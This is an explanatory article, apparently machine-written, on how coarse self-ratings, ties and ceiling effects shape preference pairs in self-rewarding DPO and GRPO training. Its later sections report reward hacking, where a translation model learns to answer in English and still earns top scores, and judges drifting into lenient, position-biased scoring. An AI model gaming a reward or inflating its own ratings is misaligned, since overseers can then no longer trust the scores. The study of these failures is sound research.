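# How Coarse Self-Ratings Shape Preference Pairs in Self-Rewarding Training

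## How does a model's score for its own answer become a preference pair?

Self-rewarding training improves a language model using the model's own feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each one, usually with a whole number from 0 to 5. It then learns from pairs of a higher-scored and a lower-scored answer, and the updated model repeats the cycle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because human judgments limit what a model can learn from them, and because a separate, frozen scoring model cannot improve along with the model it scores.

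Only six possible scores cover the range from an irrelevant reply to an expert one. Several answers by one model to the same prompt may well be close in quality, so they can easily get the same score, and the model can't learn anything from two answers with equal scores. Whether these ties damage training or only slow it down depends on how the ratings are used to update the model's weights.

### Judges, scores and pairs

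A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers. It can compare two answers and pick the better one, or give a single answer a numerical score. Training needs preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A comparison produces a pair directly. Scoring requires fewer judgments (four answers need four scores, versus six comparisons to cover every pair), but it also requires a rule for turning scores into pairs.

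AI judges also supply much of the data for ordinary preference training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in most of the popular datasets, a leading model rates the outputs of other models. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained is also the judge. Many methods of this kind still use a human-labelled starting set, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

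### What training takes from a pair

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the algorithm that turns pairs into weight changes. Previously, developers trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with a single loss function.

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two items. If the chosen answer has reward $r_c$ and the rejected answer has reward $r_r$, the chosen one wins with probability $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO expresses each reward through the language model's own probabilities. A further term in the reward depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss for one pair is the negative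 logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta h_c - \beta h_r), \qquad h_c = \log\frac{p(y_c)}{p_0(y_c)}, \qquad h_r = \log\frac{p(y_r)}{p_0(y_r)}
$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers to the prompt. The model being trained gives an answer $y$ probability $p(y)$, and a frozen reference copy gives it $p_0(y)$. The log-ratios $h_c$ and $h_r$ measure how far training has moved the model towards or away from each answer. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference; Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

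Before the first update the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that later in training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected answer. The term in brackets is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. The strength of the next update on this pair is proportional to $\sigma(r_r - r_c)$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair and has now dropped to about 0.38 because the model already ranks the two answers as the label does. If the model had ranked them the other way round by the same amount, the factor would be 0.62.

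The DPO loss does not include the judge's scores. A pair scored 5 and 1 and a pair scored 4.33 and 4 both enter the dataset as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and both start with the same loss and the same gradient factor of 0.5. Any later difference between their factors comes from the model's own probabilities, not from the score gap. Lambert describes DPO as giving every pair equal weight in this sense, and lists variants that bring a gap into the objective: one adds the difference between two reward scores, and another requires a minimum distance between the two answers' likelihoods. Yuan and colleagues used standard DPO, so their rating scale can affect training only earlier, when the scores determine which two answers form a pair and which of them counts as better.

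### The procedure of Yuan and colleagues

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant's annotators had ranked answers but not scored them out of 5, so the team had a version of the model trained only on the human-written answers write evaluations, and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. The resulting model, M1, could both answer and judge, but had not yet been trained on any preference pairs.

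A fixed model then generated new prompts, and M1 wrote four answers to each. M1 scored each answer using a prompt that describes an additive five-point scale. An answer earns one point if it is relevant and gives some information, a second if it addresses a substantial part of the question, and a third if it answers the basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a clear, well-organised and comprehensive answer written from the perspective of an AI assistant. For the fifth, the answer must be tailored to the question and reflect expert knowledge. M1 writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total.

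The wording of this scale mattered a good deal. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older multiple-choice prompt, in which the judge picks one of five described grades. They measured how often the judge's scores ranked two answers in the same order as humans did. With the same model as judge, agreement was 65.1% for the additive prompt and 26.6% for the multiple-choice one. The two scales have almost the same number of points, so the difference must come from how the prompts describe them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice grade was hard for the model to break down into separate aspects of quality.

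The judge samples its text with some randomness, so it can rate the same answer differently each time. The team therefore drew three ratings per answer and averaged them. Averaging increases the number of possible scores from six to sixteen, spaced a third of a point apart. Whether the extra values carry real information about quality depends on how the ratings vary.

The answer with the highest average score becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. Each prompt contributes at most one pair, and the two answers in the middle go unused.

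The team built 3,964 pairs from M1's answers and ratings, and DPO on these pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and rated its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.94% of these comparisons. Further training, only on pairs built from the model's own scores, raised the win rate to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3.

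Those figures come from a single run of three models, and the average answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3. Judges tend to favour long answers, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the rise may reflect length. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers rated the answers and got results in the same direction as GPT-4's.

One experiment added 11,254 answers with a perfect score of 5 to ordinary supervised training, with no rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons against the baseline and lost 30%, which is no improvement. The model improved only when training also showed it a worse answer to the same prompt.

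Much of the later work called self-rewarding has moved away from written scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, describe a field that draws its rewards mainly from token probabilities or from majority votes among sampled answers. The original recipe is still in use, and Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it on four open models in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate judge alongside the model, using pairs ranked by how the answers were produced.

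### One prompt, worked by hand

Suppose someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the model writes four answers, A to D. The judge rates each answer three times. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | First rating | Second rating | Third rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

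On the first rating alone, C has the lowest score and becomes the rejected answer. A, B and D tie for the highest score, so a program that takes the first maximum in the list picks A, and the pair is A over C. On the averages, B alone has the highest score and D alone has the lowest, so the pair is B over D, which shares no answer with the first pair.

If C's first rating had been a 4, like its other two, all four answers would have tied on the first rating and the prompt would have produced no preference pair. Averaging each answer's three ratings would still have produced a pair, with B preferred over D.

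#### The choice among equal scores

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest does not determine which answer to use when several tie for the top or bottom score, and Yuan and colleagues do not say how they broke ties. In the example, A, B and D tie for the top score on the first rating, so a random choice would pick D one time in three. The pair would then be D over C, although the averages place D below C. The choice makes no difference if the tied answers are equally good, but if the scale is too coarse to show a real difference between them, the program may pass over the best answer or pick a poor one.

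Later projects have kept the rule and added conditions. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a study of how language models can reframe people's explanations of events, uses a separate judge, breaks ties uniformly at random and requires a gap of at least 0.5 between the two scores. On a whole-number scale, this gap requirement would remove only ties. With averages of three ratings, it would also remove pairs a third of a point apart, such as 4.33 and 4. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, likewise pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one and looks for large differences. It also excludes pairs in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other, to avoid treating length as a sign of quality.

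#### Errors in order

Even when the scores aren't tied, a pair can rank the two answers incorrectly. If B is actually worse than D, the averages in the table have marked the worse answer as chosen, and DPO will raise its probability relative to the better one. Nothing in the loss can detect this mistake.

Yuan and colleagues tested their judges on human-ranked answers from Open Assistant. M1, which built the first set of pairs, agreed with the human order in 78.7% of cases, and M2, which built the second set, in 80.4%. These figures don't measure accuracy on the training pairs, because the test compared any two human-written answers to a prompt, while each training pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers the model wrote itself. Those two may be easier to order when the scores are widely spread, but hardly easier when all four scores fall between 4 and 4.33.

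Averaging three ratings can offset a random error in one of them, but not a bias the judge shows every time, such as a preference for longer answers. Chu and colleagues object that training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored answers risks reinforcing whatever biases the judge already has, because the labels come from the judge's own scores.

#### Dropped prompts

When all the sampled answers to a prompt receive the same score, the prompt produces no preference pair. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace single-answer scores with direct comparisons between candidate steps in a mathematical solution, and count how many others each step beats. They still discard ties: if the highest and lowest counts are equal, they drop the candidates and go back to the previous step.

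A side experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how many pairs can be lost when ties are dropped. They repeated the procedure with a model that had learned to answer but had received no examples of judging, and its scores "typically converged to 4". From the same number of generated prompts, they collected 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. Some of the loss came from this model sometimes failing to give a score in the required format. Training on so few pairs still improved the model over its starting point in both rounds, though it ended far behind the models from the main experiment. Because the two runs also differed in the quality of the judge, the experiment doesn't show how much of that shortfall came from having fewer pairs.

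## How often do self-ratings tie, and which pairs does that remove?

The frequency of ties depends on how the judge spreads its scores. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an answer receives score $k$. If different answers get their scores independently, two answers both receive $k$ with probability $p_k \times p_k$, and summing over all the scores gives the chance of a tie. The same reasoning for $N$ answers gives the chance of an all-tied prompt, which yields no pair:

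$$
P(\text{two answers tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad P(\text{all } N \text{ answers tie}) = \sum_k p_k^N
$$

A judge that used all six scores from 0 to 5 equally often would tie two answers 17% of the time and all four answers in 0.5% of prompts. Ties become more common as the scores concentrate on a few values.

Suppose the underlying quality of answers follows a bell curve with mean 4.1 and standard deviation 0.6, and the judge rounds it to the nearest whole number, with a maximum of 5. About 59% of answers then get a 4, 25% a 5, 15% a 3, and almost none a 2. Two answers tie about 43% of the time. When each prompt has four answers, all four tie on about 12% of prompts, nearly always with a score of 4. With eight answers per prompt, all eight would tie on 1.4% of prompts.

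### Why answers to the same prompt tie more often

These figures are too low for self-rewarding training because some prompts are easier for the model than others, so scores for the same prompt are not independent. Suppose every answer to half of the prompts scores 5 and every answer to the other half scores 3. The pooled scores are evenly split, so the formula predicts ties in 50% of pairs, but two answers to the same prompt always tie. The formula holds within a single prompt when it uses that prompt's own score probabilities. Averaging its result over prompts gives at least as many ties as applying it once to the pooled scores.

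In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%.

If we apply that split to the bell-curve example, the overall distribution stays the same, but the standard deviation among answers to one prompt falls from 0.6 to about 0.31. Two answers then tie about 67% of the time instead of 43%, and all the answers tie on about 41% of prompts instead of 12%. Sampling more answers also helps less than the simple formula suggests, because a prompt where nearly every answer deserves a 5 will stay tied however many answers the model writes.

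Landesberg's answers came from two models and more than one set of instructions. A small pilot was closer to the self-rewarding setup: one model wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts. In that pilot, 69.4% of comparisons tied.

### Tie rates in practice

Other judges that give whole-number scores also tie often. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated pairs of answers from a preference dataset from 1 to 5. Their agreement figures imply tie rates between about 43% and 69%. *IdeaReward* (2026) tests judges on research ideas. Judges restricted to whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while the project's own models, trained for this task, tied on about 1% or fewer.

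Training a judge for the task can reduce ties even when the judge still writes out a score. *IRPM* (2026) trains a model to score single answers and reports an average tie rate of 8.2%.

All of these judges scored answers that other models or people had written. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) offers indirect evidence on self-ratings. It extends self-rewarding training by having the model also evaluate its own judgments, and it averages eleven ratings per answer. It reports the judges' agreement with GPT-4 twice, once counting ties as half credit and once excluding them. Together, the two figures imply that 4% to 23% of pairs still tied after averaging, depending on the training round.

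### Pair counts from an actual run

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the most direct counts in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. As a baseline for their own method, they ran Yuan and colleagues' procedure on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and on the Instruct version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote four answers per prompt, and the number of pairs varied between rounds because of ties.

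The loss rate depends on the number of starting prompts. The paper lists 5,000 per round in the appendix, which contains the pair counts, but 4,000 in the main text.

| Model | Round | Pairs | Loss from 5,000 prompts | Loss from 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 3,696 | 26.1% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 3,588 | 28.2% | 10.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 3,646 | 27.1% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 3,075 | 38.5% | 23.1% |
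| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 | 2,957 | 40.9% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | 3,168 | 36.6% | 20.8% |

The other methods in the comparison used exactly 4,000 pairs per round. Two of them paired the highest- and lowest-scored answers using continuous rewards, which hardly ever tie, so 4,000 prompts would have given them about 4,000 pairs. This makes the lower loss rates more likely. But the team may instead have sampled 5,000 prompts and capped the other methods at 4,000 pairs, in which case the higher rates are correct.

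With either denominator, the Instruct model lost a larger share of prompts than the base model in every round. Neither model's share rose steadily over the three rounds, although ties can become more common as training pushes scores up.

### Which prompts disappear

Ties are most likely to remove prompts whose answers are close in quality or near the top of the scale. If the judge rounds quality to the nearest whole point without error, two answers 0.2 points apart tie about 80% of the time, because they get different scores only when a rounding boundary falls between them. Answers half a point apart tie about half the time, and answers a full point apart never tie unless both are above 4.5, where every answer gets a 5.

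The remaining training pairs therefore come mostly from prompts where the model's answers differ noticeably in quality, and few come from prompts where its answers are consistently good or consistently bad. If all four answers to a prompt make the same mistake and score 3, the prompt yields no pair and the model learns nothing from it.

Rounding also makes it somewhat arbitrary which pairs are kept. Answers with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 both receive a 4, so the pair is lost, while answers at 4.45 and 4.55 are almost equal but receive a 4 and a 5, so they form a pair.

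Dropping pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality may do little harm early in training. *Just Say What You Want* (2024), which describes a self-rewarding method based on prompting, argues that pairs with a large quality gap are useful at first but stop helping once the model can easily tell the two answers apart. The method therefore raises the target score for rejected answers from 3 in the first round to 5 and then 9. The paper states this as a belief behind its design, but it fits how DPO works, since a pair's gradient factor shrinks as the model learns to rank the two answers correctly. If the belief is right, a coarse scale removes more of the useful pairs as training goes on.

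### Ties that leave the prompt in place

A prompt produces a pair as long as its highest and lowest scores differ, even if several answers share one of those scores. Such ties are very common when scores are whole numbers. In the bell-curve example with independent scores, all four answers tie in about 12% of four-answer prompts, and only about 17% of prompts have both a single highest and a single lowest answer. The other 71% produce a pair, but the scores don't determine which answers go into it.

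Taking the first tied answer in the list amounts to picking one at random, because the order of independently sampled answers is unrelated to their quality. Landesberg illustrates the loss in quality with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four at the top, a random choice has an expected quality of about 0.74.

A secondary rule uses other information to choose between tied answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) ranks four answers by a weighted combination of an outside judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. Because lengths rarely match, the combined score will seldom tie. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares two answers on an ordered list of criteria and prefers the one that does better on the first criterion where they differ. Even so, only 1,220 of 3,600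 comparisons produced a preference, and the project discarded the rest as ties.

#### Choosing by length

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses length as its secondary rule, to stop answers from growing longer with every round. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of a top tier and a bottom tier:

$$
\text{top: } S \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } S \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}
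$$

The shortest answer in the top tier is chosen, and the longest in the bottom tier is rejected. In the candle-wax example, the averages were 4.67 for B, 4.00 for A, 3.67 for C and 3.33 for D. With $\rho = 0.1$, the top tier starts at 4.53 and the bottom tier ends at 3.47, so each tier contains one answer and the pair is still B over D. With $\rho = 0.4$, the limits are 4.13 and 3.87, which puts C in the bottom tier with D. If C is longer than D, the pair becomes B over C.

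A large $\rho$ lets length override differences in score, so the rule does more than break exact ties. If $\rho$ were above 0.5, the two tiers would overlap. When $\rho$ is zero, the tiers contain only answers with exactly the highest or lowest score, and the paper treats this setting as having no length control.

An ablation varied $\rho$ in the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding training, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, which also reports a length-controlled win rate that corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

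| Fourth-round setting | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Length filter at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the answers by about 12% and lowered the ordinary win rate by about four points. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.15 points, which could be chance on a test of 805 prompts. Choosing differently among answers with similar scores had a much clearer effect on the length of the trained model's answers.

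The choice of $\rho$ also varied by method and round. The ordinary self-rewarding run used $\rho = 0$ for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while the full Meta-Rewarding method went from 0 to 0.32 and finally 0.4. In Meta-Rewarding's fourth round, average length fell from 2,212 characters at $\rho = 0$ to 2,003 at 0.4, but the paper reports win rates only for 0.4.

### Ties and the two five-point prompts

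Ties also complicate measurements of a judge's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human rankings 26.6% of the time with the multiple-choice prompt and 65.1% with the additive one. Random guessing without ties would agree about half the time, so they may have counted ties as errors.

Girrbach and colleagues report two agreement figures, one with ties counted as errors and one with ties counted as correct. The difference between them shows how much the treatment of ties matters. The remaining columns below follow from these two figures.

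| Judge, 1–5 scale | Ties | Ties as errors | Ties at half credit | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 50.1% | 71.4% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 29.4% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 16.9% | 51.4% | 54.5% |

Phi-4 scores only 29.4% when ties count as errors, close to the figure for the multiple-choice prompt. But when it rates two answers differently, its ranking matches the reference 78% of the time. InternLM2.5 scores even lower when ties count as errors and, unlike Phi-4, orders pairs little better than chance.

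Yuan and colleagues don't say in their appendix how they counted ties, but they do report rank correlations. For the multiple-choice prompt, Spearman's correlation is −0.18 and Kendall's is −0.16. Kendall's is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If 26.6% of pairs were in the right order and none tied, it would be about −0.47. The reported −0.16 fits better with about 43% of pairs in the wrong order and 31% tied.

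Ties alone can't explain the negative correlation, though, because they only pull a correlation towards zero. Among the pairs it scored differently, the judge seems to have put more in the wrong order than in the right one.

Counting ties as errors also doesn't fit the paper's other results. M1 agreed with the human order on 78.7% of pairs, so at most 21.3% could have been in the wrong order, and Kendall's tau should be at least 0.57, but the paper reports 0.253. Calculating the correlation for each prompt and then averaging might explain some of the gap.

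Unreadable scores may have contributed too, since the model in this comparison, untrained as a judge, sometimes failed to score in the required format.

The 26.6% doesn't show how many training pairs the multiple-choice prompt would reverse, because an unknown share of the remaining 73.4% may be ties.

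## Why do scores crowd the top of the scale, and what is left to learn from?

A ceiling effect occurs when so many scores sit at the top of a scale that they no longer separate good answers from better ones. In self-rewarding training, this can happen because the answers improve until most of them deserve the highest score, or because the judge becomes more lenient and gives high scores to answers that are no better than before. Either change raises the average score and can produce more ties, so a rising average doesn't reveal the cause. To tell them apart, researchers have to keep either the answers or the judge fixed, for example by having each round's judge rate the same set of old answers.

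### Answers that outgrow the scale

In the bell-curve example, quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 and scores are whole numbers up to 5. If training raises the mean quality while the judge stays the same, some answers may have a quality above 5, the highest score the judge can give.

| Mean quality | Answers scored 5 | Tied pairs | All-tied prompts (four answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 25% | 43% | 12% |
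| 4.5 | 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 4.8 | 69% | 56% | 24% |
| 5.2 | 88% | 79% | 60% |

As answers improve from a mean of 4.1 to 4.5, the scale still separates them about equally well, because at 4.5 half of them score 5 and nearly all the others score 4. But between 4.5 and 5.2, the share of prompts whose answers all tie rises nearly sixfold. A training run could therefore produce a steady number of pairs for several rounds and then lose many of them quickly.

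These figures assume that answers to the same prompt are independent. If 74% of the variance lies between prompts, as in Landesberg's data, the move from 4.1 to 5.2 raises the share of tied pairs from about 67% to 88%, and the share of prompts whose answers all tie from about 41% to 78%.

The remaining pairs also carry less information. At a mean of 5.2, about 40% of four-answer prompts still produce a pair if the answers are independent. In roughly four out of five of those prompts, three answers score 5 and one scores lower. The lower-scoring answer is the one to avoid, but the choice of a preferred answer from the other three is arbitrary. Training can still reduce the model's occasional failures, but the pairs contain almost no information about what makes one good answer better than another.

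Sampling more answers recovers some of the lost prompts. At a mean of 5.2, the share of prompts whose answers all tie falls from 60% with four answers to 35% with eight. Most of the extra pairs again match a 5 with a rare lower score.

#### Answers that grow alike

Ties can also increase while the average stays the same. If the standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the mean stays at 4.1, then 79% of pairs tie, and all the answers tie in 62% of four-answer prompts. These rates are almost the same as at a mean of 5.2. Adding points above 5 would not help, because the scores crowd at 4. Reducing the ties would require smaller scoring steps or more varied answers.

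*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the current model writes both the chosen and rejected answers, so they improve together and become more alike, leaving DPO less contrast to learn from. The paper instead takes rejected answers from the initial model and uses a model trained one step further to find better chosen answers.

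The answers may differ little in quality to begin with. In one test from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, judges scored seven answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each prompt, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, compared the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. The agreement figures with and without ties imply that GPT-4 found no consistent winner in about half of these pairs, regardless of which training round's judge had selected them.

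### A judge that grows lenient

A lenient judge can produce the same scores without any improvement in the answers. If a judge adds 1.1 points to every answer before rounding, answers with a mean quality of 4.1 are scored as if their mean were 5.2, with the same tie rates as in the last row of the table. Every answer with a quality above 3.4 then gets a 5. The pairs lost to ties include ordinary answers with clear room for improvement, which the judge could often have told apart without the added points.

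Some crowding exists before self-rewarding training begins. When Yuan and colleagues prepared their examples of judging, so many answers had scored 4 that they discarded some of the 4s to make the scores less lopsided.

A top score from the judges was weak evidence that an answer was the best available. Among the human-ranked answers that a judge scored 5, between 39.6% and 44.3% were the humans' favourite, depending on the training round. Each prompt had 2.85 ranked answers on average, so picking at random would find the favourite about 35% of the time.

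#### How judging its own judgments changed the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides the clearest evidence of growing leniency because its tests held the answers fixed. The method trains the model to judge answers as well as write them. For each prompt, it selects the answer whose repeated ratings vary most. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" that reads two of the written judgments of that answer and decides which one applies the scoring rules more accurately. These decisions give each judgment a chess-style rating, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment over the lowest-rated one.

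The procedure has no independent check on whether a judgment is correct. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score in 63.04% of cases in the first round and 97.68% in the second. By the second round, a judgment could win just by giving a higher score, and each such win trained the judge to give higher scores.

When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge came to rely on their order. It preferred the first judgment shown 47.79% of the time in the first round and 87.75% in the second. The procedure already presented each pair in both orders and weighted wins by position, but the paper reports that this bias still hindered improvement in the third round. The researchers trained judging only in the first two rounds and answering in all four.

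Judges from different rounds rated the same answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. The answers had not changed, so the whole increase came from the judge.

The trained judge also began to give scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole numbers. The researchers point out that these values let the judge make finer distinctions near the top of the scale. Their appearance alone doesn't show that they track quality.

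#### Tie rates for the same answers

A tie rate for each round's judge follows from its agreement with GPT-4, written $W$ without ties and $A$ with ties at half credit:

$$
t = \frac{W-A}{W-0.5}
$$

For the original Llama model, $W$ is 56.49% and $A$ is 55.95%, which gives a tie rate of 8%. After supervised training on examples of judging, the tie rate is 17%. The table then compares ordinary self-rewarding training with Meta-Rewarding on the same 170 or so pairs of answers.

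| Judge after | Ordinary self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18% | 10% |
| Round 2 | 22% | 23% |
| Round 3 | 4% | 23% |
| Round 4 | 5% | 22% |

The original model tied on 14 pairs and the final Meta-Rewarding judge on 37, a difference that chance doesn't easily explain. Both judges' scores were averages of eleven ratings per answer, so many of the remaining ties probably came from answers that received the same rating every time. The increase was not steady, and the ordinary self-rewarding judge ended with fewer ties than the original, so repeated self-rewarding doesn't always make a judge tie more often. In this experiment, the tie rate stayed high only when the model had also trained on its own preferences among judgments.

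A low tie rate didn't mean a judge was good either. When the final ordinary judge gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The final Meta-Rewarding judge tied more often, but it agreed with GPT-4 on 60% of the pairs it didn't tie. There were so few pairs that this gap could be due to chance.

The model's answers improved even though the judge was lenient. On AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% after four rounds, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding training. The paper still lists frequent ties and scores crowded near the maximum as limitations, and says the judge's leniency made the crowding worse. It suggests scoring several aspects of quality separately, or comparing answers.

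### What a tie does in group-based reinforcement learning

Judges' scores now often enter training through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, instead of DPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation to obtain an "advantage":

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
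$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so the group gives GRPO no preference among its answers to train on, and the same is true for DPO.

When only some answers in a group have the same score, self-rewarding training with DPO pairs a highest-scoring answer with a lowest-scoring one, while GRPO uses the whole group and gives tied answers the same advantage. GRPO therefore doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between tied answers, but it also can't favour the best of them.

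| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of the first three | Advantage of the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4.90, 4.90, 4.90, 4.89 | 0.004 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The last three groups produce exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards, so a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a difference of four points. When nearly all rewards are close to the maximum, tiny differences that may be random can produce full-sized updates.

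Whole-number scores avoid differences of a hundredth of a point. But when two nearly equal answers fall on either side of a rounding boundary, their scores differ by a full point, and GRPO treats that gap like any other one-point gap.

Some projects leave out the division. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) omits it when training a reward model for machine translation, following an earlier variant called Dr. GRPO. The group 5, 5, 5, 4 then gives advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, while 5, 5, 5, 1 gives +1 and −3. Small gaps produce small updates, but equal scores still give advantages of zero.

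### How often judges reach the maximum

Yang and colleagues measured how often two strong judges gave a translation the highest score the prompt allowed. They tested seven sets of translations, first having the judges score each translation separately, then having them score all the candidate translations for a sentence together.

| Judge | Maximum score, rated singly | Maximum score, rated together |
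|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

The translations were the same in both conditions, so their quality alone can't explain the high single-answer scores. A judge that sees only one fluent translation may not deduct a point for an error that becomes clear only in comparison with another candidate.

An untrained judge's scores can crowd the top far more severely, even on a much finer scale. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to plan solutions to programming problems, and a second, frozen model wrote the programs. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, rate the plans from 0 to 10 to one decimal place, which allows 101 possible scores. It gave the maximum to 573 of 600 plans (95.5%). At that rate, at least 91% of pairs would tie at the top.

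The training results are consistent with the judge adding almost no information. Half of the reward measured whether the finished program passed its tests. The other half multiplied the plan's quality score by how much the plan improved the second model's chance of success. With nearly every quality score at its maximum, both halves measured little more than whether the program worked. Training with this reward averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, close to the 52.3% from rewarding test results alone. The average was 54.9% with a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell a good plan from flawed plans for the same problem.

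#### High scores for bad answers

During reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to give answers that get the maximum score without being good. This differs from both earlier causes of a ceiling effect because the answers may get worse while the judge stays fixed. Yang and colleagues observed this when they trained a translation model with different rewards. A separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the scores below, which are out of 100.

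| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Single-answer scores | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Continuous reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Joint scores | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With single-answer scores, the reward climbed quickly and levelled off near the maximum. Translation into English improved almost as much as with joint scoring, but translation into other languages collapsed because the model often answered in English and the judge kept rewarding those answers.

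Ties can't explain that collapse, because they would have slowed learning, and the model instead learned the wrong behaviour very effectively. Yang and colleagues report that the continuous reward model, which hardly ever produces ties, also rewarded answers in the wrong language, so a finer scale doesn't prevent a judge from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

### Do more ties mean worse training?

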